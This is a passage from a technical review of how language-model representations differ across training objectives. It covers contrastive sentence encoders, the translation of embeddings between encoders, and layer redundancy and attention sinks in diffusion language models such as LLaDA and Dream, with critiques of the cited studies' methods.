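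The decoder-only models improved substantially when they could use bidirectional attention over the input during instruction tuning, and they overtook the encoder-decoders on tasks without examples in the prompt. This result and the causal-encoder test with Gemma both suggest that a model can get much of the benefit of an encoder without a separate decoder.

These are task scores, and there is little direct evidence about representations. Zhang and colleagues found that the decoder's cross-attention concentrates on a subset of input tokens that hardly changes from one output token to the next. They did not probe the vectors or compute similarity scores, but their finding suggests that a few encoder vectors carry much of the information the decoder uses. If so, a probe that averages over all positions could miss that information.

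## Contrastive sentence encoders

Developers rarely train a sentence encoder from scratch. They usually take a pretrained backbone, such as BERT or the encoder half of T5, combine its token vectors into one vector per text, and train it further with a contrastive loss. Comparing such an encoder with its backbone shows what contrastive training changes in a model that can already process language, but not which features a contrastive loss would produce by itself.

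CLIP is a well-known exception. OpenAI trained its text encoder from scratch, alongside an image encoder, so that a caption and its image would get similar vectors. But CLIP's captions are paired with images, not other texts, so it isn't a clean test of contrastive training on text. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice on the same text pairs, once from random weights and once from a pretrained backbone.

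### Ten probes during contrastive training

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings*, studied BERT during contrastive fine-tuning with SimCSE. This method pairs each sentence with itself by running it through the network twice with different random dropout, which gives two slightly different vectors.

They measured the representation rank, which counts the main directions of the sentence vectors, in much the same way as Meng and colleagues. The rank rose sharply at first and then declined. As it rose, the vectors of different sentences spread out more evenly, but the two vectors of each sentence moved apart. After the peak, the spread stayed about the same and the two vectors moved closer again.

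During training, they also ran ten probes, nine of which Alajrami and Aletras had used:

| Accuracy during training | Property |
|---|---|
| Fell, then recovered | sentence length; depth of the parse tree; top-level phrases |
| Rose | which words the sentence contains; number of the subject; number of the object |
| Fell | neighbouring words swapped; two clauses swapped |
| Fluctuated | tense of the main verb; a noun or verb replaced |

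Jung and colleagues suggest that the last four properties matter less for sentence similarity. The design of SimCSE supports this for word order. The two copies of a sentence always have the same word order, so the loss doesn't reward the encoder for ignoring it. But the loss hardly rewards preserving word order either, because the wrong answers are unrelated sentences from the batch, which the encoder can distinguish by their words alone. Training on paraphrases that reorder the words should further reduce the word-order information the encoder keeps.

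The decline on swapped neighbours is probably the most informative result, because Alajrami and Aletras's random-label model did clearly worse than their masked-prediction model on that probe, but not on length, tree depth or tense. SimCSE therefore seems to make something BERT learned from masked prediction harder to recover from the sentence vector. However, no control model continued masked training for the same number of steps, so further training of any kind could explain some of these trends.

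Jung and colleagues tested the role of rank by controlling it. For this they used a smooth version of the measure. If $\lambda_j$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th main direction, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j \lambda_j \log \lambda_j\Big).$$

Four directions with equal shares give a rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the rank is about 1.2. The encoders were tested on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between those ratings and the encoder's cosine similarities, times 100. Over ten random seeds, ordinary SimCSE averaged 80.9. Pushing the rank down throughout training raised the average to 84.1 and reduced the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.4. Pushing the rank up after the peak lowered the average to about 76.

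These are interventions, so they are better evidence than the correlation between rank and performance that Jung and colleagues also report. Meng and colleagues treated low effective rank as a deficiency in masked models, but here a lower rank improved the encoder, at least for judging similarity, so rank alone is a poor measure of a representation's quality.

### Separating contrastive training from the attention mask

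When the backbone is a next-token model, developers often remove its causal mask before the contrastive step. Feng and colleagues, whose anisotropy measurements were discussed earlier, probed Llama models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters at each stage of this conversion. They tested the original model, a version with bidirectional attention and further training on masked words, and versions that then also had contrastive training.

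One of their tests used five-word sentences like "The chef burned the soup". A probe predicted a property of one word from the vector at another, for instance whether "chef" is animate from the vector at "soup". In the original Llama, this worked poorly when the vector came before the word being predicted, as expected under a causal mask. Bidirectional attention with masked training largely fixed this, but it made earlier words harder to recover, and accuracy fell with distance. Contrastive training restored accuracy at all positions.

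The pattern was similar for two properties of verbs: whether the verb describes an action with an endpoint and whether it describes something that lasts. The bidirectional models did worse than the originals, and contrastive training improved them. After contrastive training, the larger Llama outperformed both sizes of BERT on both. Contrastive training also recovered some of the performance the bidirectional models had lost in predicting people's ratings of how concrete a word is, but it didn't consistently improve on the original model. On ratings of how strongly a word relates to senses such as vision and hearing, only the larger model with unsupervised contrastive training did better than its original.

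The attention mask can't explain the changes in the contrastive step, because attention was bidirectional before and after it. The earlier stage is harder to interpret, since it changed the mask and the loss together. Extra training could also have contributed to the recovery, but no control model received more masked training instead to test this.

Feng and colleagues examined only the last layer, which may explain the whole pattern. Next-token training and this recipe's masked training both use a last-layer vector to predict the word at the following position. Contrastive training removes that task. If it averages the vectors over all positions, as is usual in this recipe, it also encourages each vector to contain information about the whole sentence. Middle layers might have shown much less damage and therefore much less recovery.

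### Two backbones before and after

Strong enough contrastive training might erase the differences between backbones. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* by giving the same contrastive training to both backbones in each pair, one of which was a further-trained version of the other.

In one pair, the second model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after DeepSeek had fine-tuned it for reasoning. In the other, the second model was that DeepSeek model after long reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. All of these backbones are next-token models, so the experiment tests whether differences from later training survive, not whether differences from the pretraining objective do.

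Linear CKA between the two models was high for the reinforcement-learning pair and became higher after contrastive training. It was much lower for the fine-tuned pair. Chan and colleagues also compared local neighbourhoods. For each token vector they found the $k$ nearest other vectors in each model and calculated

$$\frac{\text{neighbours in both models}}{\text{neighbours in either model}}.$$

The result is 1 if the two models agree completely. These are averages over layers, before and after contrastive training:

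| Difference between the backbones | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.052 → 0.069 | 0.068 → 0.068 | 0.132 → 0.091 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.455 → 0.451 | 0.484 → 0.474 | 0.577 → 0.531 |

With ten neighbours, a score of 0.474 means the two models share about six, and 0.068 means they share about one. Contrastive training therefore made the reinforcement-learning pair more similar in their overall arrangement, as measured by CKA, but not in their neighbourhoods.

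Chan and colleagues go too far in calling the local differences irreversible. Contrastive training lasted only 781 steps, and longer training might have had a different effect. They also don't report the neighbour overlap between two embedding models trained from the same backbone with different seeds. If that overlap were also about 0.47, there would be no lasting local difference to explain. The comparison also uses individual tokens at every layer, so it doesn't measure how well the final text vectors agree.

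Chan and colleagues also applied Procrustes alignment and scored how closely the resulting rotation matches each coordinate in one model to a single coordinate in the other. The reinforcement-learning pair scored 0.863 after contrastive training. The other three comparisons, including the same pair before contrastive training, scored between 0.108 and 0.161. They describe the pair's rotation as nearly one-to-one even before contrastive training, but a score of at most 0.161 hardly supports that. The later agreement probably arose because the two models had related weights and trained on the same examples, and so received similar updates.

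Some differences between backbones still affect benchmark scores after contrastive training. In four pairs of embedding models whose backbones differed by reinforcement learning, the two models scored within 0.7 points of each other on every benchmark. Embedding models made from Qwen3-0.6B before and after its developers' fine-tuning scored 53.5 and 41.5, respectively, on a large multilingual benchmark. The same two models differed by at most 1 point on code and on reasoning-intensive retrieval, so the effect of the backbone also depends on the task.

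### Translating vectors without paired texts

A researcher can fit a map from one sentence encoder's vector space to another's if both encoders have embedded enough of the same texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, fit such a map without any shared texts. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each encoder, computed from two separate sets of texts.

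It works by training small networks that convert each encoder's vectors into a common space and back out into either original space. Four requirements guide the training:

- As in Yuan and Søgaard's alignment without known pairs, separate networks, called discriminators, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones. The same applies to the two encoders' vectors in the common space.
- A vector converted into the common space and back into its own space should return unchanged.
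- A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should also return unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between texts.

The first requirement alone would allow a translator that produces realistic vectors for the wrong texts. The others restrict it to translations that preserve the arrangement of the texts. In a test on one pair of encoders, removing any one of the round-trip requirement, the similarity requirement or the discriminators for the common space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero. Because adversarial training is unstable, Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

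The main experiment used five encoders. GTR is built on T5, Granite on RoBERTa, and E5, GTE and Stella on BERT. To evaluate a translation, Jha and colleagues compared each translated vector with the target encoder's vectors for 8,192 texts and recorded how often the correct vector was closest. A random guess would be correct about once in 8,192 attempts.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the networks with a single linear map. The method first subtracts each encoder's mean vector and scales all vectors to the same length. It then groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters across encoders by comparing how similar the clusters are to one another within each space. For example, if clusters about cooking, football and baseball form the same triangle in both spaces, the distances between them are enough to identify each one. Because a single matching is unreliable,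 the method repeats this 30 times and combines the results.

These matches provide rough partners for individual vectors. The method fits the best rotation to the partners, rotates all the vectors, finds better partners and fits again. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is close to a rotation. The method uses about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor.

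The table groups the results by backbone and includes both directions of translation. The first three columns of numbers give the share of texts matched correctly. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a vector translated by Dar's method and the correct vector.

| Backbones | No translation | vec2vec | Linear map | Cosine, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and BERT | 99–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 0.65 |
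| BERT and RoBERTa | 0% | 95–99% | 98–99% | 0.57 |
| BERT and T5 | 0% | 82–100% | 96–98% | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa and T5 | 0% | 99% | 99–100% | 0.57 |

### What remains of the backbone

Vectors from the BERT-based encoders can be compared without translation. The Stella vector nearest to a text's GTE vector almost always belongs to the same text. Networks trained separately from scratch have unrelated axes, so this agreement must come from a shared origin, presumably BERT's released weights. Contrastive training moved the vectors (the cosine between the GTE and Stella vectors of the same text is 0.56) but kept the axes aligned.

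This comes from BERT's weights rather than from masked prediction. Granite is based on RoBERTa, which was also trained by masked prediction, yet its vectors have a cosine of about 0.01 with those of the BERT-based encoders, and no texts match without translation.

Encoders whose backbones share a training objective could still match better after translation. In that case, the RoBERTa-based encoder (Granite) should be closer to the BERT-based encoders than to the T5-based one (GTR), since T5 learned by encoder-decoder denoising. In Dar's results, Granite is equally close to both, with an average cosine of 0.57. The BERT-based encoders are slightly closer to Granite (0.57) than to GTR (0.52), which may reflect a small effect of the objective. But there is only one T5-based encoder and one RoBERTa-based encoder, and they also differ in size and contrastive training data, so the 0.05 gap has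 several possible causes. All three backbones also learned to restore missing text, and the main experiment included no encoder built from a next-token model.

The cosines show only limited agreement. A cosine of 0.52 means the translated vector's direction accounts for only about 27% ($0.52^2$) of the correct vector's squared length. The translated vector is still easily recognisable, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A flexible map fitted to paired texts might find more agreement, so 27% isn't an upper limit on what the encoders share.

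Jha and colleagues report higher cosines, between 0.74 and 0.92, but these are less informative. They also tried a method that pairs up the two sets of vectors, with access to the correct candidates. From Granite to GTE, this method matched almost no texts correctly but still got a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.87 for vec2vec. GTE's vectors evidently lie in a narrow cone, so even the wrong text has a similar vector. Dar's method avoids most of this problem by removing the mean.

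### Is the geometry universal?

Jha and colleagues see their results as compelling evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on the same representation of the world. But the results can't show that the training objective doesn't matter, because all five encoders finished with contrastive training on text. The strong form also covers only networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

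This shared finish could produce the common geometry by itself. Suppose that two encoders learned perfectly from the same pairs of texts. The ideal contrastive score depends only on how the pairs were drawn, apart from a free term for each text. If $f$ and $f'$ are the two encoders' vectors, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are their constants in the loss, then

$$\frac{f'(x)\cdot f'(y)}{\tau'} = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\tau} + d(x).$$

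Swapping $x$ and $y$ changes neither dot product, so $d(x)=d(y)$ and the free term is the same constant for every text. Comparing a text with itself gives $1/\tau' = 1/\tau + d$. Substituting this value of $d$ and rewriting the dot products as distances leaves

$$\lVert f'(x)-f'(y)\rVert^2 = \frac{\tau'}{\tau}\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2.$$

Distances in the two spaces are therefore the same up to one common factor, so rotating or reflecting one space, shifting it and rescaling it turns it into the other. Dar's method finds almost exactly this kind of map. The argument does not rely on any facts about the backbones.

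Real encoders don't meet these conditions. They train on different pairs, they don't learn them perfectly, and some process queries and documents differently. But developers make similar choices about which texts belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it, and this could give their encoders similar geometry. One could test how much contrastive training contributes by trying the same translation methods on averaged vectors from BERT, T5 and a GPT model before any contrastive training. If the methods worked equally well there, contrastive training would not be the explanation.

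The matching test is also fairly easy. Its 8,192 texts were chosen at random from a Wikipedia-based collection of questions and answers and are mostly about different things, so an encoder's coarse arrangement of topics may be enough to identify the right one. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records, accuracy between different backbones fell to between 1% and 60%. From Granite to GTE, it fell from 95% to 8%, although the average cosine was still 0.85. This could be because the records resemble one another or because the translators had never been trained on medical text. The first explanation would fit Chan and colleagues' finding that overall arrangement became more similar but local neighbourhoods did not.

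Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained from scratch on images and captions, worked much less well. From CLIP to Granite, 72% of texts were matched correctly, but only 35% were in the other direction. Between CLIP and GTE or E5, accuracy was at most 1%. At least part of this low accuracy is due to the translation method, vec2vec, rather than to a difference in geometry. CLIP and Stella could be translated with 31% and 61% accuracy, and Stella's vectors match GTE's without any translation. A usable mapping from GTE to CLIP therefore exists, by way of Stella, but vec2vec did not find it.

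Results with paired texts are similar for newer encoders. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found CKA scores between 0.595 and 0.881 among commercial and open embedding models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. They also trained a classifier on one model's vectors and tested it on another's after a linear map. Accuracy fell by at most 1 point in 12 of 16 comparisons and by 5.8 points in the worst. However, the classification tasks had between two and 14 categories, and they fitted each map on texts from the same task. A map could therefore succeed by aligning the few directions that separate the categories. The companies also don't fully disclose how they trained their models, so it is impossible to tell what the models have in common.

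Gorbett and Jana extended the test to next-token models. They mapped one model's last hidden vectors into another's space and generated text with the second model's output layer. This worked for some pairs, especially those with similar tokenizers. In their layer-by-layer analysis, linear alignment appeared only in the last one or two layers. They conclude that the models share an output space but not necessarily the computation behind it. A test that ends in an output layer favours vectors close to the output, so it may miss other similarities in earlier layers. Still, the result is consistent with the alignment coming from a shared training target rather than a universal representation.

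### A diffusion model as the backbone

Giving different backbones the same contrastive training is a more direct way to look for traces of the original objective. *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with Dream 7B, a masked diffusion model, and three next-token models. All the encoders used bidirectional attention during contrastive training and averaged the last layer's vectors. Some of the next-token models first went through a short period of masked training with bidirectional attention. This was the study's version of LLM2Vec, the conversion recipe behind the models that Feng and colleagues probed.

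| Backbone | Long documents | Reasoning | Following instructions | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.3 | 22.6 | 14.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, LLM2Vec | 42.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 | 24.1 | 21.5 | – |
| Mistral 7B, LLM2Vec | 58.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 30.6 | 16.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LLM2Vec | 55.9 | 27.7 | 16.0 | – |
| Dream 7B | 62.2 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 65.0 |

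(For Llama 3 without LLM2Vec, the paper gives an average of 32.3 on long documents, but its eight task scores average 36.3.)

The first three columns are retrieval tests. In the reasoning test, for example, the encoder must find a theorem that helps solve a given problem. Zhang and colleagues report that the diffusion model, Dream, did 20% better on long documents and 8% better on reasoning, but these figures are differences in points from Llama 3 with LLM2Vec, one of the weaker competitors. Dream leads the best next-token model on each test by 3.6 points on long documents and 2.6 on reasoning. It has no lead on following instructions or on the 15 general tasks.

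Qwen2.5 is the fairest comparison, because Dream started from its weights. Dream scores 6.3 points higher on long documents and 2.6 points higher on reasoning than whichever version of Qwen2.5 did better on each test. The reasoning lead comes entirely from two of the four tasks, both about theorems. The two models are practically tied on competition maths, and Qwen2.5 is 2 points ahead on programming problems.

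Even these two models aren't well matched. Dream started from Qwen2.5 and trained on another 580 billion tokens of text, code and maths. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mostly taught it a new way of generating text, since Qwen2.5 had already trained on trillions of tokens. But that much extra data, including maths, could easily improve a model's handling of theorems, whatever the objective. A suitable control would be Qwen2.5 trained further on the same tokens with next-token prediction.

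Dream was also trained far more with bidirectional attention. The version of Qwen2.5 without LLM2Vec first used it during contrastive training, and LLM2Vec adds only a short training phase on Wikipedia text. LLM2Vec lowered Qwen2.5's reasoning score by 2.9 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how little data it used and how simple that data was. Dream's advantage could therefore come from its attention mask, its extra data or the diffusion loss, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

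Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the importance of bidirectional attention by restoring the causal mask at test time. On one of the theorem tasks, Dream's score fell from 48.3 to 0.7 and Mistral's from 33.7 to 9.6. They conclude that Dream depends more on context from both sides, which is a reasonable description of the trained encoders. But both models had just been trained with bidirectional attention, so removing it tests them under a condition they weren't trained for. The drop doesn't show how well either would do if its contrastive training had used a causal mask. On programming problems, the causal mask raised Mistral's score from 20.7 to 34.9, above every encoder in the table, though Zhang and colleagues found that the answer labels for this task were noisy.

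The contrastive training was short, with about 16,000 examples for the long-document test and 10,000 for the reasoning test. In the ideal case described above, the training pairs determine the geometry and the backbone makes no difference, so the gaps between backbones should shrink as contrastive training continues. When Zhang and colleagues increased the training set for one of the theorem tasks from 2,000 to 10,000 examples, Dream kept a substantial lead over Qwen2.5. But sets that small can't show whether the lead would persist with the millions of examples that developers often use.

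## Diffusion models trained from scratch

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from random weights, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a next-token model. LLaDA is probably the only large diffusion language model trained from scratch, according to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026). Most of the evidence about training diffusion models from scratch therefore comes from LLaDA alone.

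*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5 to separate the effect of diffusion training from that of the starting weights. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer, attention mask and depth (32 layers versus 28), so differences between them can't be attributed to the loss alone.

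### Similarity between neighbouring layers

Goel and colleagues did not compare one model's vectors with another's. They measured how much each layer changes a model's own vectors. If $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the measure is the average over positions of

$$\cos\big(h_\ell^{(i)},\, h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}\big).$$

Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so a cosine near 1 means the update is short compared with the vector or points in nearly the same direction. Even a cosine of 0.95 allows a sizeable change, since an update at right angles to the vector can be a third as long as the vector.

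In LLaDA, the cosine exceeded 0.95 in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and this pattern hardly changed during generation. Qwen2.5 showed a different pattern, and Dream closely matched it. Goel and colleagues also compared neighbouring tokens within a layer. Their cosine stayed above 0.9 in the lower half of LLaDA, while in Qwen2.5 and Dream the vectors changed substantially from one token to the next at every depth. They conclude that diffusion training produces more "global" representations, which combine information from the whole text, and that Dream's initial next-token training had a lasting effect on its representations.

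These profiles record only how far the vectors move, so two models with identical profiles could have unrelated features. Dream and Qwen2.5 would be easy to compare directly, because they probably still share much the same axes. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines how the computation changes in this pair.

### Skipping layers

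If a layer hardly changes the vectors, the model might work without it. To test this, Goel and colleagues ranked each model's layers by similarity and removed the highest-ranked ones, but never two neighbouring layers. Where a layer was removed, the vectors went unchanged to the next remaining layer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of problems solved with 0, 2, 4 and 6 layers removed. GSM8K and MATH-500 test maths, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

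| Test | LLaDA | Dream (base) | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79, 75, 74, 74 | 74, 75, 50, 16 | 21, 10, 5, – |
| MATH-500 | 38, 41, 33, 37 | 36, 25, 18, 9 | 7, 10, 7, 0 |
| HumanEval | 53, 51, 48, 44 | 64, 61, 39, 5 | 46, 36, 15, 3 |
| MBPP | 56, 60, 56, 52 | 44, 21, 35, 6 | 63, 39, 17, 12 |

LLaDA kept 92% of its score on average with six layers removed. Dream kept 78% and Qwen2.5 kept 63% with only two removed. The Qwen2.5 figure excludes MATH-500, where its score with all its layers was too low for a percentage to mean much.

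Qwen2.5's score on GSM8K is also suspiciously low. It solved 21% of the problems, while Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, solved 74%. The prompt or the method of extracting answers may have suited Qwen2.5 badly, in which case its GSM8K result is weak evidence about the effect of removing layers. The programming results are more convincing, because Qwen2.5's scores there were reasonable with all layers in place and fell by about 70% when four were removed.

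LLaDA's greater depth doesn't explain its robustness. Removing six layers takes out 19% of LLaDA and 21% of each of the other two models, but LLaDA still kept 89% of its score with seven layers (22%) removed.

Dream's results are the most informative because Dream shares LLaDA's masked diffusion loss, bidirectional attention and generation by gradual unmasking, yet it kept only 17% of its score with six layers removed. Those three properties are therefore not enough to make a model robust to skipping. The starting weights are the most obvious remaining explanation, but Dream also had different training data and predicts each hidden word from the vector one position earlier. Goel and colleagues conclude that the diffusion objective causes the redundancy, but a comparison of three such different models can't establish that.

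The scores also reflect more than redundancy. On MBPP, Dream's score fell from 44% to 21% with two layers removed, then recovered to 40% with three. The method removes layers cumulatively, so the three layers included the first two. Removing another layer can't have improved Dream's programming ability, but it may have changed something incidental, such as the format of the answers.

High similarity also doesn't mean that a group of layers is dispensable. When Goel and colleagues allowed the removed layers to be neighbours, LLaDA kept 40% of its GSM8K score with eight layers removed, compared with 94% under the original rule and 62% for eight layers chosen at random. The result also depends on how the model reuses earlier computations during generation. With a different method, LLaDA kept 68% of its GSM8K score with six layers removed, instead of 94%.

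*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that LLaDA needs its early layers. Neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, but removing the first four layers cut the number of correct answers on ten GSM8K problems from seven to none. Removing layers 15–18 left three correct, and removing the last four left one. Ten problems is a very small sample, though a fall from seven to zero is hard to attribute to chance. Much of the damage may come from losing the first layer, which changes the vectors more than the others do. Zhong and colleagues did not run the test on a next-token model.

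### One very large coordinate

A high cosine need not indicate redundancy, because one large coordinate can dominate it, like the rogue dimensions in BERT. Suppose that two vectors share one coordinate of size $c$, and that their remaining coordinates form vectors of length $r$ with a cosine of $\rho$ between them. The cosine of the complete vectors is

$$\frac{c^2 + r^2\rho}{c^2 + r^2}.$$

If the shared coordinate is $c = 100$ and the remainders are perpendicular with length $r = 10$, the cosine is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. The two vectors look nearly identical even though their remainders are unrelated. Unrelated remainders give a cosine above 0.95 whenever $c$ is more than about 4.4 times $r$.

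Conzelmann and colleagues found such a coordinate in LLaDA. They ran 128 web texts through the model, both intact and with varying shares of the tokens masked. Throughout roughly the first half of the layers, one coordinate out of several thousand was extremely large at every position, up to five times as large as the next largest. In Llama 3.1 8B, a next-token model with almost the same architecture, different coordinates were largest in different layers, and none dominated.

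Conzelmann and colleagues then set LLaDA's large coordinate to zero in the similarity calculation. Early layers had looked almost identical even when they were more than 15 layers apart, and much of that similarity disappeared once the coordinate was removed. Removing Llama's largest coordinate barely changed its result. LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama's, so the coordinate doesn't account for all the redundancy. The paper shows the similarities as heat maps and gives no summary figure for what remains.

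This weakens the evidence from Goel and colleagues' similarity profiles. They chose the cosine because it ignores a vector's length, but a single large coordinate can still dominate it. This also affects the comparison of neighbouring tokens. If every position has the same large value, all the tokens look alike, even if none of their vectors contains information about the whole text. The layer-skipping results don't depend on the cosine, since they measure whether the model still solves problems.

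Conzelmann and colleagues also removed the coordinate while the model was running. On a small set of GSM8K problems, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 83% to 0%, and it answered one question by repeating the word "buy". Removing Llama's largest coordinate reduced its accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

They call the coordinate an indispensable carrier of information but also compare it to a constant bias, and a constant contains no information about the text. The collapse may instead come from a change of scale. LLaDA rescales each vector to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step. In the example above, removing the shared coordinate shortens each vector from about 100 to 10, so rescaling would make the remaining coordinates about ten times as large as usual. Whether this happened depends on where in the network they removed the coordinate. Replacing the coordinate with its average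 value would be a better test. If the model still worked, the collapse would be due to the missing constant, not to lost information about the text.

### Overtraining

In next-token models, the later layers are usually the redundant ones, and researchers often attribute this to undertraining. Conzelmann and colleagues argue that LLaDA's early layers are redundant for the opposite reason. Their evidence comes from the model's weights. For each weight matrix $W$, they took the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. If $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ are the eigenvalues, the Hill estimator compares the largest $k$ of them with the next one:

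$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

$\alpha$ is 2 when each of the largest eigenvalues is about 2.7 times the next one, and 1.5 when each is about 7.4 times the next one. A low value therefore means a few directions dominate the matrix. According to the theory that Conzelmann and colleagues use, a low value is a sign of strong training, but a layer with a much lower value than the others is overtrained.

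LLaDA's early layers had very low values, while Llama's values were fairly even. This fits the overtraining explanation, but it doesn't show that overtraining produced the large coordinate. The network could be using a few dominant weight directions to create the coordinate, whether or not overtraining is the reason. Checkpoints from LLaDA's training would be better evidence, because they would show whether the coordinate appeared late and kept growing.

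### A small pair trained on the same text

Conzelmann and colleagues also trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model, each with about 160 million parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text in the same order. They write that only the training objective differed, but their appendix lists bidirectional attention among the changes for the diffusion model. Differences between the two models therefore cannot come from data, tokenizer, depth or initialising the diffusion model from a next-token model, but they could come from the attention mask.

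They averaged the cosines between layers within the first four layers and within the last four:

| Model | First four layers | Last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| Next-token | 0.818 | 0.829 |

As in the large models, the early layers are more similar to one another in the diffusion model, and the late layers are more similar in the next-token model. Each average covers 16 values, which apparently include each layer's cosine of 1 with itself. Without those, the early layers would average 0.84 in the diffusion model and 0.76 in the next-token model, and the late layers 0.72 and 0.77, so the differences between the models are somewhat larger than they look.

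The experiment has no baseline for how much the similarities vary with the random seed. Conzelmann and colleagues trained each type of model three times, but with different learning rates, and they don't report how much the similarities varied. The gaps may well be real, since the within-model CKA tables in *Logic Before Language* varied little with the seed.

The small diffusion model did not develop the large coordinate. Conzelmann and colleagues expected this, because such extreme values usually appear only in much larger models. The small model's higher early similarity must therefore have another cause, which supports the claim that some redundancy in LLaDA is separate from the coordinate. But the pair provides no evidence that diffusion training produces the coordinate. One large diffusion model trained from scratch is not enough to distinguish an effect of the objective from a peculiarity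 of LLaDA.

They also tested how much the early layers matter by deleting weights. When they deleted half of LLaDA's weights, taking more from the early layers (58% in the first, falling to 42% in the last) gave 8.4% higher accuracy than the reverse, whereas for Llama it gave 8.4% lower accuracy. The small pair showed the same contrast once the share deleted exceeded about 40%. These results are better evidence that the early layers matter less after diffusion training than the cosines are, because deleting weights intervenes on the model. A third small model, trained on masked diffusion with a causal mask as in Xue and colleagues' experiment, could show whether the loss or the attention mask is responsible.

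A brief search found no other study that compares the representations of next-token and masked diffusion models trained from scratch on the same text. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained such a pair on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, but measured only their training and output. The next-token model reached its lowest validation loss after 14,000 steps and then got worse, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped at 20,000. This agrees with Prabhudesai and colleagues' larger experiments.

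The diffusion model's stories also had more varied openings. Of 1,000 stories from the next-token model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% opened with a five-word sequence that no other story shared, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model. However, Vicentino used different sampling settings for the two models, including a repetition penalty for the diffusion model alone. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once, so the difference can't confidently be attributed to the objective.

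### Attention sinks

A Transformer's attention weights at each position must add up to 1, even when the other positions hold no information useful to it. In that case, much of the weight usually goes to a few tokens known as attention sinks. In next-token models, the sink is typically the first token, the only one that every position can attend to under a causal mask.

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for attention sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, a model for text and images that started from LLaDA. They counted a token as a sink if the attention it received, averaged over all positions, was far higher than for other tokens. In LLaDA, the main sink tended to move right as the model filled in the text, sometimes staying in one place for several steps before disappearing. In Dream, it moved from right to left. MMaDA's sinks mostly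 stayed in place.

The sinks may move partly because of how these models generate text. Mask symbols made up 37% of the sinks in LLaDA and 32% in Dream, and a sink on a mask symbol has to change or disappear when the model replaces the symbol with a word. But the diffusion loss and bidirectional attention don't always make sinks move, since MMaDA has both.

Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, then on HumanEval.

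| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76 / 37 | 75 / 37 | 73 / 39 | 55 / 35 |
| Dream | 82 / 60 | 79 / 64 | 78 / 61 | 75 / 57 |
| MMaDA | 54 / 16 | 53 / 16 | 54 / 18 | 37 / 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 / 66 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Blocking a single attention sink almost completely disabled Llama, while the diffusion models lost at most 3 points. When ten were blocked, LLaDA lost 21 points on GSM8K, so it still depends on its sinks to some extent.

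The test differed between the two types of model. For the diffusion models, Rulli and colleagues identified the sinks at one generation step and blocked them at the next, by which time a sink could have moved. For Llama, they identified sinks from the attention of the last token alone. The diffusion models may therefore have kept some of their sinks. MMaDA is some evidence against this explanation, because its sinks mostly stay in place and it still tolerated the loss of five, but most of its layers had no clear sinks to block.

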